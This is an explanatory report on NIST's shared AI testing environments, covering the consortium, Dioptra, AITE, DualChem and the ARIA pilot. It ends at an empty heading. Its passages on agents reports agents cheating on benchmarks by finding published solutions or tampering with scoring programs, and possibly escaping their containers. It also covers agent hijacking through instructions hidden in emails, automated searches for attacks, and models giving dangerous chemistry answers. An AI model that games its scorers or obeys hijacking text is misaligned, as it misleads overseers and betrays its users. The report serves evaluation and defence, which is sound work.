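# Shared testing environments for AI systems: NIST's 2023 aim, its testbeds, and who can test frontier models

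## What did NIST set out to provide in 2023, and what became of the plan?

A testing environment for artificial intelligence (AI) is everything needed to test an AI system: the system itself or access to it, a set of tasks with their data, software that runs the tasks and scores the results, and the computers to run it all on. Companies that develop AI systems have such environments and test their own products in them. In late 2023, the United States government set out to make these environments more widely available and gave the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

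NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, works out how to measure things reliably and helps industry write standards. It has no power to regulate AI, so no company would have to use anything it built. Its main publication on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is a voluntary guide to help organisations manage the risks of their systems.

### The notice of November 2023

The plan first appeared on 2 November 2023 in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) announced a NIST consortium of the same name (AISIC) and invited companies, universities, non-profit groups and other government bodies to join. Applicants sent a letter of interest describing what they would contribute, and NIST chose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Selected applicants had to sign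 a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which outside organisations work with a US federal laboratory. Members were to contribute expertise, "models, data and/or products", space for visiting researchers and workshops, and "infrastructure support for consortium projects". Under the law on CRADAs, the laboratory may contribute staff time, equipment and facilities, but it may not pay its partners. NIST would therefore have to fund anything expensive from its own budget or rely on members to donate it.

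Two of the nine tasks NIST gave the consortium mention testing environments. Item 3 concerns secure ways of developing generative AI, and part 3b calls for "guidance to ensure the availability of testing environments". Item 4 reads, in full: "Develop and ensure the availability of testing environments." Unlike a guidance document, which an agency can finish and publish, an environment needs an owner who keeps it running, renews its test tasks as models improve and decides who gets access.

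The notice contains no definition of a testing environment, no budget, no deadline and no rule about who may use one. NIST does not seem to have had a settled definition. Seven weeks later, in a request for information, NIST (2023) asked the public about the "definition, types, and design of test environments", among dozens of other topics.

The idea came from Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 directed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to develop testing environments and help ensure their availability, in coordination with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. The order also directed the Energy Department to plan its own AI testbeds. A testbed is a standing facility or piece of software in which many parties can run rigorous, repeatable tests. In its press release on the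 consortium, NIST (2023) listed "creation of test environments for AI systems" among the duties the order had given it. It added that the new US AI Safety Institute, of which the consortium was a core element, would coordinate with other agencies on building testbeds.

### The four parts, and the case for sharing them

Testing an AI model can be compared to crash-testing a car. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press described how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the data, shares the results with the public and sets national standards. An AI test needs a system to test, a task, software and computers, and a crash test has a counterpart for each. The car is the system under test, and the dummy, the wall and the speed of impact make up the task. Sensors and a scoring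 rule turn the crash into a number, as software does in an AI test, and the crash hall corresponds to the computers.

AI testing differs from car crash testing in two ways that matter for what NIST was trying to do. First, road-safety officials can buy a car from a dealer, but nobody can buy an AI model that its developer has not released, so an outside tester needs the developer's permission and sometimes deeper access than a paying customer gets. Second, a crash-test wall works as well on the thousandth car as on the first, but test questions become less useful once they enter a model's training data, because a high score may then reflect little more than memory.

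The first reason for testers to share an environment, rather than each build their own, is that scores from different environments are hard to compare. Two teams can put the same questions to the same model and report different results because one of them allowed three attempts per question, worded the instructions differently, or gave the model more computing time. If both teams use the same software and settings, any remaining differences in scores come from the models.

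Cost is another reason to share testing environments. Experts have to write hard tasks and check the answers, programmers have to build the software, and large models need a great deal of computing. An organisation that wants to test one product before buying it is unlikely to pay for all this, but it might well use an environment that someone else has already built. Sharing also makes testing more independent. A developer that writes its own test, runs it on its own machines and decides which results to publish controls every step, however honest its staff may be. If another organisation runs the environment, someone outside the developer can repeat the test.

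A tester with excellent free software may still lack one of the other three parts: a good set of unpublished questions, a budget for computing or the developer's permission to look inside the model. The models, data, products and infrastructure that NIST asked consortium members to contribute would together have covered all four parts. But NIST set no minimum for any of them, and a member could meet the notice's requirements by offering expertise in economics or workforce skills instead.

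### From Safety Institute to "Super Intelligence"

The consortium began work in January 2024 and grew to more than 280 organisations. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the members included state and local governments, non-profit groups, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that had prompted the consortium. In an executive order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he described his predecessor's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". NIST had presented the consortium as serving the Biden order's priorities, so the revocation removed the presidential instruction behind item 4. The consortium survived. One likely reason is that NIST had cited provisions of the US Code, including the statute on CRADAs, as its legal authority for the notice, and the revocation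 did not affect them.

The institute that the consortium belonged to has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) stated that the centre would stay within NIST and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and collaborative research. Lutnick had outlined the idea at an awards ceremony in May. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes his remarks that companies would want a place to go to have a model checked and that "we're not going to regulate it". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* gives the view of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

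The second change, a new name for the centre, very probably resulted from an executive order. President Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term in official documents. By 12 October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. Its description of the centre's role as industry's point of contact is the one from June 2025, with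 "SI" in place of "AI".

Changes in who runs the centre probably matter more than its name. Burke reported in November 2026 that it received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader. The Commerce Department had hired one director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told Burke that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters had already relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to that office.

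### The consortium's new name and its six groups

The consortium kept its original name longer than the institute did. In March 2026 NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that more than 290 organisations had signed the consortium's CRADA and that a "re-envisioned" consortium was on the way. It arrived on 29 May, when NIST (2026) published a second notice in the Federal Register retitling AISIC as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and revising the scope of its research. NIST announced six task groups the same day:

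- The first drafts standards for test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), NIST's collective term for checking whether a system works as required. NIST refers to these early texts as "zero drafts" and will pass them to the private bodies that write standards.
- Annotation for AI Risks and Validity prepares a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
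- Evaluation and Measurement Methods collects the gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation and ranks them by priority.
- BENGAL works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack in language models.
- Documentation Cards writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
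- Chemical and Biological Security, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring AI's bearing on those two fields.

No task group's title or description mentions testing environments. Most of the groups produce documents or exchange knowledge, which is closer to the guidance in item 3b than to the building work in item 4. The ARIA tool kit comes closest to being part of an environment. NIST has built shared environments in these years, including the Dioptra software and the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported AITE's launch in July. NIST does not list Dioptra or AITE as the work of a task group.

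NIST may have dropped item 4. Its press release and the abstract of the 2026 notice do not repeat the promise. The notice's focus areas, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), range from health care and agriculture to evaluation methods and high-security data centres, but do not include testing environments. These omissions are not proof, since a project on evaluation methods could include building a testing environment. Outsiders also have little means of checking, because NIST's page for applicants says that the complete list of consortium activities, with their goals and outcomes, goes to members.

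### Broader goals, or safety dropped?

NIST says the consortium has grown. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, it wrote that "much of the Consortium's previous work will continue" alongside a stronger focus on measurement, standards, security, investment and "economically beneficial adoption". Two months earlier, in the press release, it had promised to continue only "some" of that work. It did not name the work that would end in either document. In the FAQs, NIST also said it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", so the old consortium had evidently slowed down well before it changed its name.

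Others noticed mainly that the word "safety" was missing. The National (2026) opened its report by saying that a body from the Biden years had dropped it from its name, and MeriTalk pointed out that the centre had done the same a year before. A name alone is weak evidence, and the lists of expertise that NIST wants from members are better. The 2023 list had seventeen fields, and the October 2026 version has eleven. NIST removed seven: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods. It added one, security vulnerabilities. Testing methods and infrastructure support remain on the list.

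The critics have a point about subject matter, since NIST no longer asks for people who study fairness or who attack models to find their faults, at least under those headings. But NIST chose to revive the chemical and biological group, which deals with some of the gravest harms anyone has proposed testing for. The new consortium looks narrower on social harms but still interested in security. We can't infer much from this about shared environments. A consortium devoted to adoption would need them nearly as much as one devoted to safety, because a hospital or bank deciding whether to adopt a system also wants to know if it works.

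In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but the amended CRADA that it sent to existing members in 2026 limits what they may say publicly about the consortium to one short prescribed text. They may also repost NIST's own announcements, and they must send a draft of any opinion article to NIST for clearance. The prescribed text includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", so the consortium will not tell an organisation how a company's model performs. CAISI tests commercial models for the government, under separate voluntary agreements with the developers.

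## How do NIST's shared testbeds work, and what can they not test?

NIST has built three kinds of shared testing environments, which differ in who holds the model, the test data and the computers. Dioptra is free software that testers download and run on their own machines, with their own models and data. In AITE, developers submit their models to NIST, which holds the data and runs the tests. The third kind is for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. It is an imitation office where testers can attack an agent without harming anyone.

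### Dioptra: testing on one's own machine

Dioptra began as a computer security tool. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described a testbed for testing attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open-source development started in 2022 and that the software left its trial stage on 26 July 2024, with version 1.0.0. That version added a web page for running experiments, user accounts and a record of where every element of an experiment came from. NIST listed the release among its responses to the Biden order's instruction on testing environments. In May 2026, NIST's project page, *Dioptra*, listed 1.1.0 as the current version.

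NIST's *Motivation*, a page of the software's documentation, sorts attacks into three types. An evasion attack alters what the model receives, such as by adding barely visible noise to a photograph or placing a colourful printed patch in front of a camera. A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the model learns something false. An oracle attack, also called a privacy attack, probes a model to copy it or to learn about its training data. Defenders can clean the model's inputs or change how they train it.

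A defence that stops one attack on one model may fail against a different attack or on a different model, so a thorough tester has to try many combinations. Five attacks, four defences, three models and two datasets already make 120. Dioptra's designers dealt with this by dividing an experiment into interchangeable parts. A tester can replace the attack and leave everything else as it was. According to NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, an experiment runs as follows:

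1. The tester writes each operation as a function in the programming language Python. One function prepares a dataset, another trains a model, another alters images to fool it, and another measures how well it does. The tester registers the functions in Dioptra inside containers called plugins.
2. A short text file chains the functions into a workflow, which Dioptra calls an entrypoint. One entrypoint might prepare the data, train the model and save it. A second might load the images, work out how to alter them and save the altered set. Dioptra checks that the parts fit before anything runs: if a function expects a table and would receive a piece of text, NIST explains, the software flags the mismatch.
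3. The tester attaches the entrypoints to an experiment and submits a job, choosing its settings. This can happen on the web page, from a Python program or through the REST API, an interface by which other software sends Dioptra commands.
4. The job waits in a queue until a worker, the process that executes jobs, picks it up. When it has finished, the tester reads the logs and the saved files.

NIST's beginners' tutorial, *Running Hello World*, takes a user through all of this to print a one-line greeting. It warns that a job may stay in the queue forever if the queue's name does not exactly match the name in the worker's configuration file.

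Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95 of 100 ordinary photographs, but only 20 of 100 after an attack has altered them. With a defence that cleans the photographs first, it correctly labels 75 of the altered ones and 90 of the ordinary ones. The defence recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attack, but adds five errors on the ordinary photographs. To decide whether to use it, the tester needs all four numbers and needs to know that nothing else changed between the runs. Dioptra helps with the second requirement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Dioptra Test Platform*, it takes snapshots of the parts and keeps the full history of each experiment, so a second tester can repeat the work. The department expects developers, buyers, auditors and organisers of testing competitions to use it.

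Dioptra supplies only the software, so the tester has to provide the model, the data and the computers. The standard installation runs on ordinary processors, but experiments typically need a lot of computing power, and SC Media reported that NIST had officially tested the software on a server with four graphics processors. Several teams can share one installation, which would spread the cost. But the description of version 1.1.0 still lists access controls as "coming soon", as the 2024 description did, and organisations that don't fully trust each other would want those controls before sharing an installation.

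Dioptra is more seriously limited in testing closed models, which people can use only over the internet because the developer keeps the files. Dioptra runs any Python code, so a tester should be able to write a function that sends questions to a closed model and records its answers. But Dioptra was built to measure poisoning and evasion attacks. Poisoning requires control of the training data, and the strongest evasion attacks use the model's internal parameters to compute how to alter an image. A customer of a closed model can't control the training data or see the parameters, so in practice Dioptra is still mainly for models that the tester can run locally. The UK AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of NIST's centre, designed its free software, Inspect, around language models, and a tester can use it on a closed model through the developer's interface. Inspect is the more natural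 choice for comparing commercial chatbots, while Dioptra suits a manufacturer that has trained its own image classifier and wants to know how easily someone could fool it.

### AITE: a test whose questions stay secret

Dioptra can't protect a test from contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The risk grows when testers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. AITE avoids this by keeping the questions at NIST. NIST (2026) called AITE a "sequestered testbed environment" in its 27 July announcement.

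Outsiders can take part in two ways. Data providers give NIST a dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do the task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. A hospital could find out which model reads its scans best without hiring anyone to run the test. Keeping the data secret also allows some providers to take part who could never publish their data. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for government information that is sensitive but not classified.

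The programme is at an early stage. NIST's road map (2026) sets out four phases and a long-term goal of hundreds of tests, but in the first phase NIST will accept only "a very limited number" of additional tests and models. The programme launched with three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images, and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Test Results* calls it "Example Model 1", and NIST's *AITE Overview* adds only that it is open source and dates from autumn 2025. The table compares its scores with those that a model could get under NIST's formulas without looking at the images. Lower scores are better in every row.

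| Test | Trials | Example model (95% confidence interval) | Without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.5 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1 |

The first test comes from quantum science. A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons, and physicists tune one by changing voltages and studying diagrams of how it responds. The model sees part of such a diagram and must give the probability that it shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST's specification (2026) defines the score as the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. The example model scored 0.27, which is worse than the 0.22 at most that a model would score by answering "one third each" every time. It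 may still have some ability to read the diagrams, because squared error heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. If the correct answers are clear-cut, a model that always gave one answer with full certainty and was right about 60% of the time would also score 0.27, although picking at random would make it right only a third of the time.

In the genomics test, the model is given a picture of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants, places where a person's genome differs from the reference. It has to judge whether the whole list is correct. NIST chose difficult regions of the genome for this test. NIST (2026) scores the model by averaging two error rates: how often it accepts a faulty list and how often it rejects a correct one. The example model scored 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and with 10,000 trials chance is not a plausible explanation. Reversing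 all its answers would have lowered the score to 0.44. The model may detect something real in the pictures but draw the wrong conclusion from it, or it may sometimes have given neither of the two permitted answers, a case for which the specification has no rule.

The example model did much better on public safety, where it had to decide whether three frames from a video showed evidence of an emergency. The score is the share of events missed plus a weight times the share of false alarms. The weight works out at 1,980 because NIST (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss and assumes that 1% of cases are real events. With 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score, so the example model's 0.069 must mean that it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events.

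That is a good result, but the weighting is odd for an emergency service. A model that caught every event but raised two false alarms would score worse than one that ignored the pictures and always answered "no", though a fire brigade might well prefer the first. The task is also easier than a dispatcher's. Actors performed scripted events, and where there is an event, the three frames show its start, middle and end, so the model doesn't have to find it in the video.

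Outsiders can make these calculations because NIST publishes its formulas, but they can't see the images or the answer key. Only NIST and the data provider can therefore find mistakes in AITE's answer keys. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on automated tests, reports how such mistakes affected results on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Some of the answers in the key were wrong, so an agent that confidently solved one of those tasks was marked wrong and looked overconfident. When the Princeton researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, the measured ability to predict success improved for almost every agent. NIST and the data provider have not checked all three AITE tests equally closely. Four experts independently inspected every labelled diagram in the quantum test. For the 10,000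 genome images, NIST relied on a labelling method that earlier work had validated, and an expert made spot checks.

Keeping the questions secret also doesn't make a narrow test broader. NIST warns in the FAQs that a result on one AITE task should not be expected to carry over to new data. Developers volunteer their models and NIST publishes the scores under the developers' names, so a developer that expects to do badly has a good reason not to take part.

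### DualChem: secret questions about dangerous chemistry

Besides AITE, NIST's partnerships have produced another test with hidden questions. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds testing infrastructure for governments and businesses, released DualChem, which it had developed with CAISSI under a CRADA from February 2025. It has 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts compiled the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

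Scale's more worrying finding was that the models showed no pattern of answering questions with large benefits and little risk and refusing those with little benefit and large risk, as a cautious model would. Their judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts', and even when they identified that an answer could help someone do harm, they usually gave it. AITE's three tasks measure only whether a model is useful, whereas DualChem also tests whether it should have answered.

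Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the key was to use questions no model had seen and to withhold the data. That makes the accuracy figures more believable, but readers have to rely on Scale, which wrote the questions, ran the models and reported the results. Scale also has a commercial interest in the test being well received, because it hopes to build more of them for the government. Scale wanted to know how much a model could help a novice, but correct answers are only indirect evidence of that, because the novice would still have to do the laboratory work.

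Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model is closed. A tester who uses the developer's interface sends every question to the developer's computers and has to trust the developer not to keep them for training. A sequestered testbed can remove the need for that trust only if the developer provides a copy of the model to run inside it, which is a lot to ask of a company whose model is its most valuable property.

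### Agents need an office to work in

Dioptra and AITE both suit models that take an input and return an answer. An agent, by contrast, reads emails, opens files and sends messages, and each step changes the conditions for the next. To test an agent, evaluators have to provide a small environment for it to work in and be able to reset that environment so that the next agent starts from the same state.

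CAISI built a replica of Google's suite of office programs from scratch, with thousands of realistic files and other data generated by language models, as NIST told its advisory committee in March 2026. CAISI uses it to study agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The centre published its first experiments on hijacking in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has since released an improved version of its evaluation code, so outside testers can run this kind of test themselves if they have a model to run it on.

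A fixed list of attacks goes out of date, as a list of questions does, because developers learn to block the attacks on it. The model then looks secure until somebody invents a new attack. CAISI told the committee that security tests often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. It therefore built a system that searches for attacks automatically. Using a method modelled on evolution, the system keeps the attempts that work best, varies them and tries again. It measures how much effort it takes to break each model, which is more informative than a pass or a fail because a determined attacker can probably break any current model eventually. CAISI reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones.

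One run per task isn't enough for agents either. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and gave each agent every task five times. Agents often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another under the same conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail, although agents often coped well with real technical faults. Between early 2024 and late 2025 the models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. A test that runs each task once would give the same score to an agent that always fails at the same 30% of its tasks and an agent that fails at a different 30% each day. The first agent's owner can give the failed tasks to a person, while the second's has to check everything.

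An agent may also score well by cheating, and CAISI has published research on how agents try to do this on standardised tests. The tools an agent needs for honest work can also help it cheat. An agent with an internet connection can look for a published solution, and one that can edit files may be able to interfere with the program that scores it. The score is then a poor measure of the agent's ability, and the cheating may not be detectable from the final result alone.

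The best remedy is to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. The Princeton researchers used another language model to check transcripts against a list of rules. They found that the most common violations in the customer-service tasks were wrong charges and refunds, which did not show in the final scores. They want evaluators to publish transcripts routinely, but this is difficult for a sequestered testbed because a transcript normally contains the question. If AITE ever tests agents, NIST will have to choose between letting outsiders look for cheating and keeping its questions secret, or let a few trusted reviewers see both the transcripts and the questions.

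Tests of agents must also contain them. An image classifier only returns a label, but an agent that can run programs and send messages might affect computers outside the imitation office, either through a mistake in the set-up or because it has found a way out. Dioptra's workers run in software containers, which keep programs apart but are a weaker barrier than a separate machine with no outside connection. Cutting the environment off from the internet reduces the risk and also prevents the agent from looking up answers. But many of the jobs that people want agents to do require the internet, and an agent's behaviour without it is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave with it.

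## What did the ARIA pilot measure, and what did it show?

NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in May 2024 to find out what happens when people use an AI application. An accuracy score can show that a travel chatbot gives wrong flight times, but not whether a traveller would notice the mistake or book the trip anyway. CAISI's replica office for testing agents has no people in it, and neither Dioptra nor AITE involves observing anyone using a model. In its FAQ, NIST (2024) described ARIA as an effort to develop a testing environment and counted it as work towards fulfilling the Biden order's instructions.

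### From conversation to score

ARIA has three layers. In the testing layer, people or scripts hold conversations with an application. In the assessment layer, trained annotators read the conversations and answer set questions, and the human testers fill in questionnaires. In the measurement layer, NIST combines these answers into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a score from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk.

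The testing layer uses three kinds of test. In model testing, a script sends the application a fixed list of prompts to check that it does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday task, such as planning a dinner.

NIST calls the rules guardrails. An application violates one by releasing something it should withhold or by withholding something it should release, so an application that refuses every request fails.

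Developers keep their models on their own computers and give NIST a login. Modern applications rely on models too large for NIST to import, according to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024). All testers use the same chat window, which hides the application's name. The application may adapt to a tester during a conversation but must reset afterwards. Remote access suits closed models better than AITE's arrangement does, although it sends every prompt to the developer's computers. NIST tests only what an owner submits, so it can't use ARIA to examine a product against the developer's wishes.

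### Three harmless scenarios

NIST ran the pilot, ARIA 0.1, in the autumn of 2024. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application attempted one or more of three scenarios, which NIST designed as harmless stand-ins for serious risks:

- In TV Spoilers, the application discusses a series without giving away the plot. The spoiler stands for privileged information, such as private data, trade secrets or instructions for making something dangerous.
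- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits a user's diet, allergies and budget. This stands for the harms of personalisation, in particular the risk that an application serves some groups of people worse than others.
- In Pathfinder, it gives travel advice. The risk is that it confidently states falsehoods, for example by giving driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

The field testers, who were volunteers from the federal government, first chatted with an application about anything they liked. They then carried out the tasks and said how much they trusted the answers and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the red teaming online with NIST and opened it to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled.

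Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Branching Out*, the paper that sets out the mathematics of CoRIx, that 51 red teamers and 19 field testers contributed to the pilot's scores. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) had written in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that a fully operational ARIA would use hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers.

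### What the annotators found

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 conversations. NIST's procedure required them to pass a quality test first and to judge only the text, without guessing at anyone's intentions. It also withheld which kind of test each conversation came from, though a red teamer's tricks are often easy to recognise.

The most important question was whether the application had violated a guardrail. Four annotators handled it, and NIST (2025) gives their answers before and after what it calls calibration:

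| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| Did not reach the question | 223 | – |

Annotators answered "yes" in 185 of 630 clear judgments (29%) before calibration, and found violations in 49 of 267 judgments (about 18%) after it. NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, a set of workshop slides, puts "feedback and calibration" after the first round of annotation, so the annotators presumably discussed how to apply the rules and then settled on answers. The totals don't show how much of the drop came from annotators changing their minds and how much from NIST counting a different set of conversations.

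The earlier counts suggest that the question was hard. Annotators who reached it were unable to answer 15% of the time, even with reference material defining what counted as a violation. The 964 judgments average almost two per conversation, but the totals don't show how often two annotators disagreed about the same conversation. Two people who each answer "yes" 29% of the time could agree about every conversation or never say "yes" to the same one.

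The 18% figure also doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into trouble. It includes conversations in which red teamers were trying to cause a violation, and it counts applications that withheld too much along with those that revealed too much.

### Working out one score

CoRIx is what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below by a rule that the designers choose. In the pilot, NIST mostly used the mean. It used the median for the field testers' questionnaires, and at the top it took the highest of the three test scores. NIST published example scores for three applications, including a meal planner built on an open-source model. Its score works out as follows:

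1. For the fixed prompts, the annotators' answers produced 9.00 for basic functioning, 7.00 for the quality of responses, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction. The mean is 6.30.
2. For red teaming, the annotators' answers came to 3.74 and the red teamers' own to 3.05. The mean is about 3.39.
3. For field testing, the annotators' answers came to 3.56 and the testers' own to 2.03. The mean is about 2.80.
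4. The overall score is the highest of these, 6.30.

The meal planner's final score came entirely from a script of eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The prompts included requests for a vegetarian version, one for under $50, one for a person with nut allergies and one that was "the more raw, the better". The people who used the application had no effect on the score. If NIST had averaged the scores from the three kinds of test, the meal planner would have scored 4.16.

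Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed faults the annotators saw, that the model may cope badly with single automated prompts, or that the script may not resemble how people plan meals. The users' inattention is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the trained annotators also found the conversations with real people much less troubling. They answered the same five questions about all three kinds of conversation, and the published means are 6.30 for the script, 3.41 for red teaming and 2.84 for field testing.

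The script is a more likely cause. Several of its prompts read like replies, such as one that begins "Actually, this is what I meant". If the script sent each prompt separately, the application had to answer a complaint about missing cheese without having suggested a recipe.

A good argument for taking the highest score is that each kind of test is meant to find faults the others miss, so a good result on one doesn't cancel a bad result on another. For example, a meal planner that scored 1 with red teamers, 1 with ordinary users and 10 on a set of allergy prompts would average 4, and a buyer who saw only the average might never learn of the danger.

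But the highest score is also the one most likely to be too high by chance. If the true risk is 3 on all three tests and each measurement is typically off by about 1, the highest of the three will average about 3.8. Small samples make this worse, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. The rule also penalises thorough testing, since adding a fourth test can raise the overall score but never lower it. Taking the maximum makes sense only if NIST also reports how uncertain each score is, and the pilot did not carry that uncertainty through the calculation. NIST says it is working on ways to do this and to give some answers more weight than others.

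### What the three examples have in common

The other two examples had different results. Scores are comparable only within a column, because each column combines a different application with a different task.

| Kind of test | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
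| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application got its overall score from a different kind of test. The travel planner would have looked almost faultless on the fixed prompts alone, and its weaknesses appeared only when people tested it. This is the pilot's best evidence for ARIA's basic idea, although it comes from only three examples.

The TV application's field tests show how questionnaires can help explain annotators' scores. Testers' answers gave the application a risk score of 0.0, the lowest possible, for revealing spoilers, while annotators' answers gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. Testers may not have recognised spoilers for series they hadn't seen, or the application may have been too cautious, which also counts as a violation. The second explanation fits the testers' other answers, which gave the application 5.00, the middle of the scale, for unhelpfulness, incompleteness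 and dissatisfaction.

The scores for superfluous information are hard to believe. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing and exactly 4.69 each in red teaming. Three models doing three different jobs are unlikely to include superfluous information to the same degree. NIST had only 65 annotations in the category that includes this question, so the near-identical scores may come from how it processed sparse data. Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content among the recurring risks they found, but I would give that finding little weight.

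NIST made modest claims for the scores. Greenberg and colleagues wrote that CoRIx can't yet rank models. Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA at the time, said in AFCEA's interview series *On Point* that NIST had not designed the programme for oversight or certification. A hospital or government department could not have used the pilot's CoRIx scores to choose between two products.

### Can a TV spoiler stand in for a dangerous secret?

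One objection to the pilot is that keeping quiet about the end of a television series is nothing like refusing to help someone make a weapon, so an application might do well at one and badly at the other. Developers had to adapt their applications to the spoiler rule for the pilot, whereas a model's refusal to discuss weapons usually comes from its general safety training and from separate filters. Spoilers are also easier to recognise than dangerous help, which can come in pieces that each look innocent.

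NIST replies that a stand-in can change the protected information while preserving how people seek it. Schwartz and colleagues point to NIST's tests of speaker recognition, which began in 1996. Those tests used recorded telephone speech, under varied conditions such as background noise, to test the general skill that banks and call centres need, without being set up in either. Stand-ins are also practical, because NIST could not reasonably invite hundreds of strangers to extract private data or weapons instructions from a chatbot.

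The comparison with speaker recognition is imperfect. Recognising a voice in a recording plainly takes the same skill as recognising one on a call to a bank, but it is an open question whether protecting spoilers takes the same skill as protecting dangerous knowledge. NIST could find out by testing the same applications on both and checking whether those that leak one also leak the other. Schwartz and colleagues wrote in the design document that each series of evaluations would establish how valid its scenarios were, but the pilot's seven applications, spread over three scenarios, were too few to do this. Scale AI's DualChem avoids the problem by asking real chemistry questions.

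With the meal planner, NIST wanted to study whether an application serves some groups worse than others, but CoRIx pools everybody's answers. An application that worked well for vegetarians and badly for people who keep kosher could get the same score as one that was mediocre for both. To see the difference, NIST would have to score each group separately, which would take far more than 19 field testers.

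### The missing report and the end of the programme

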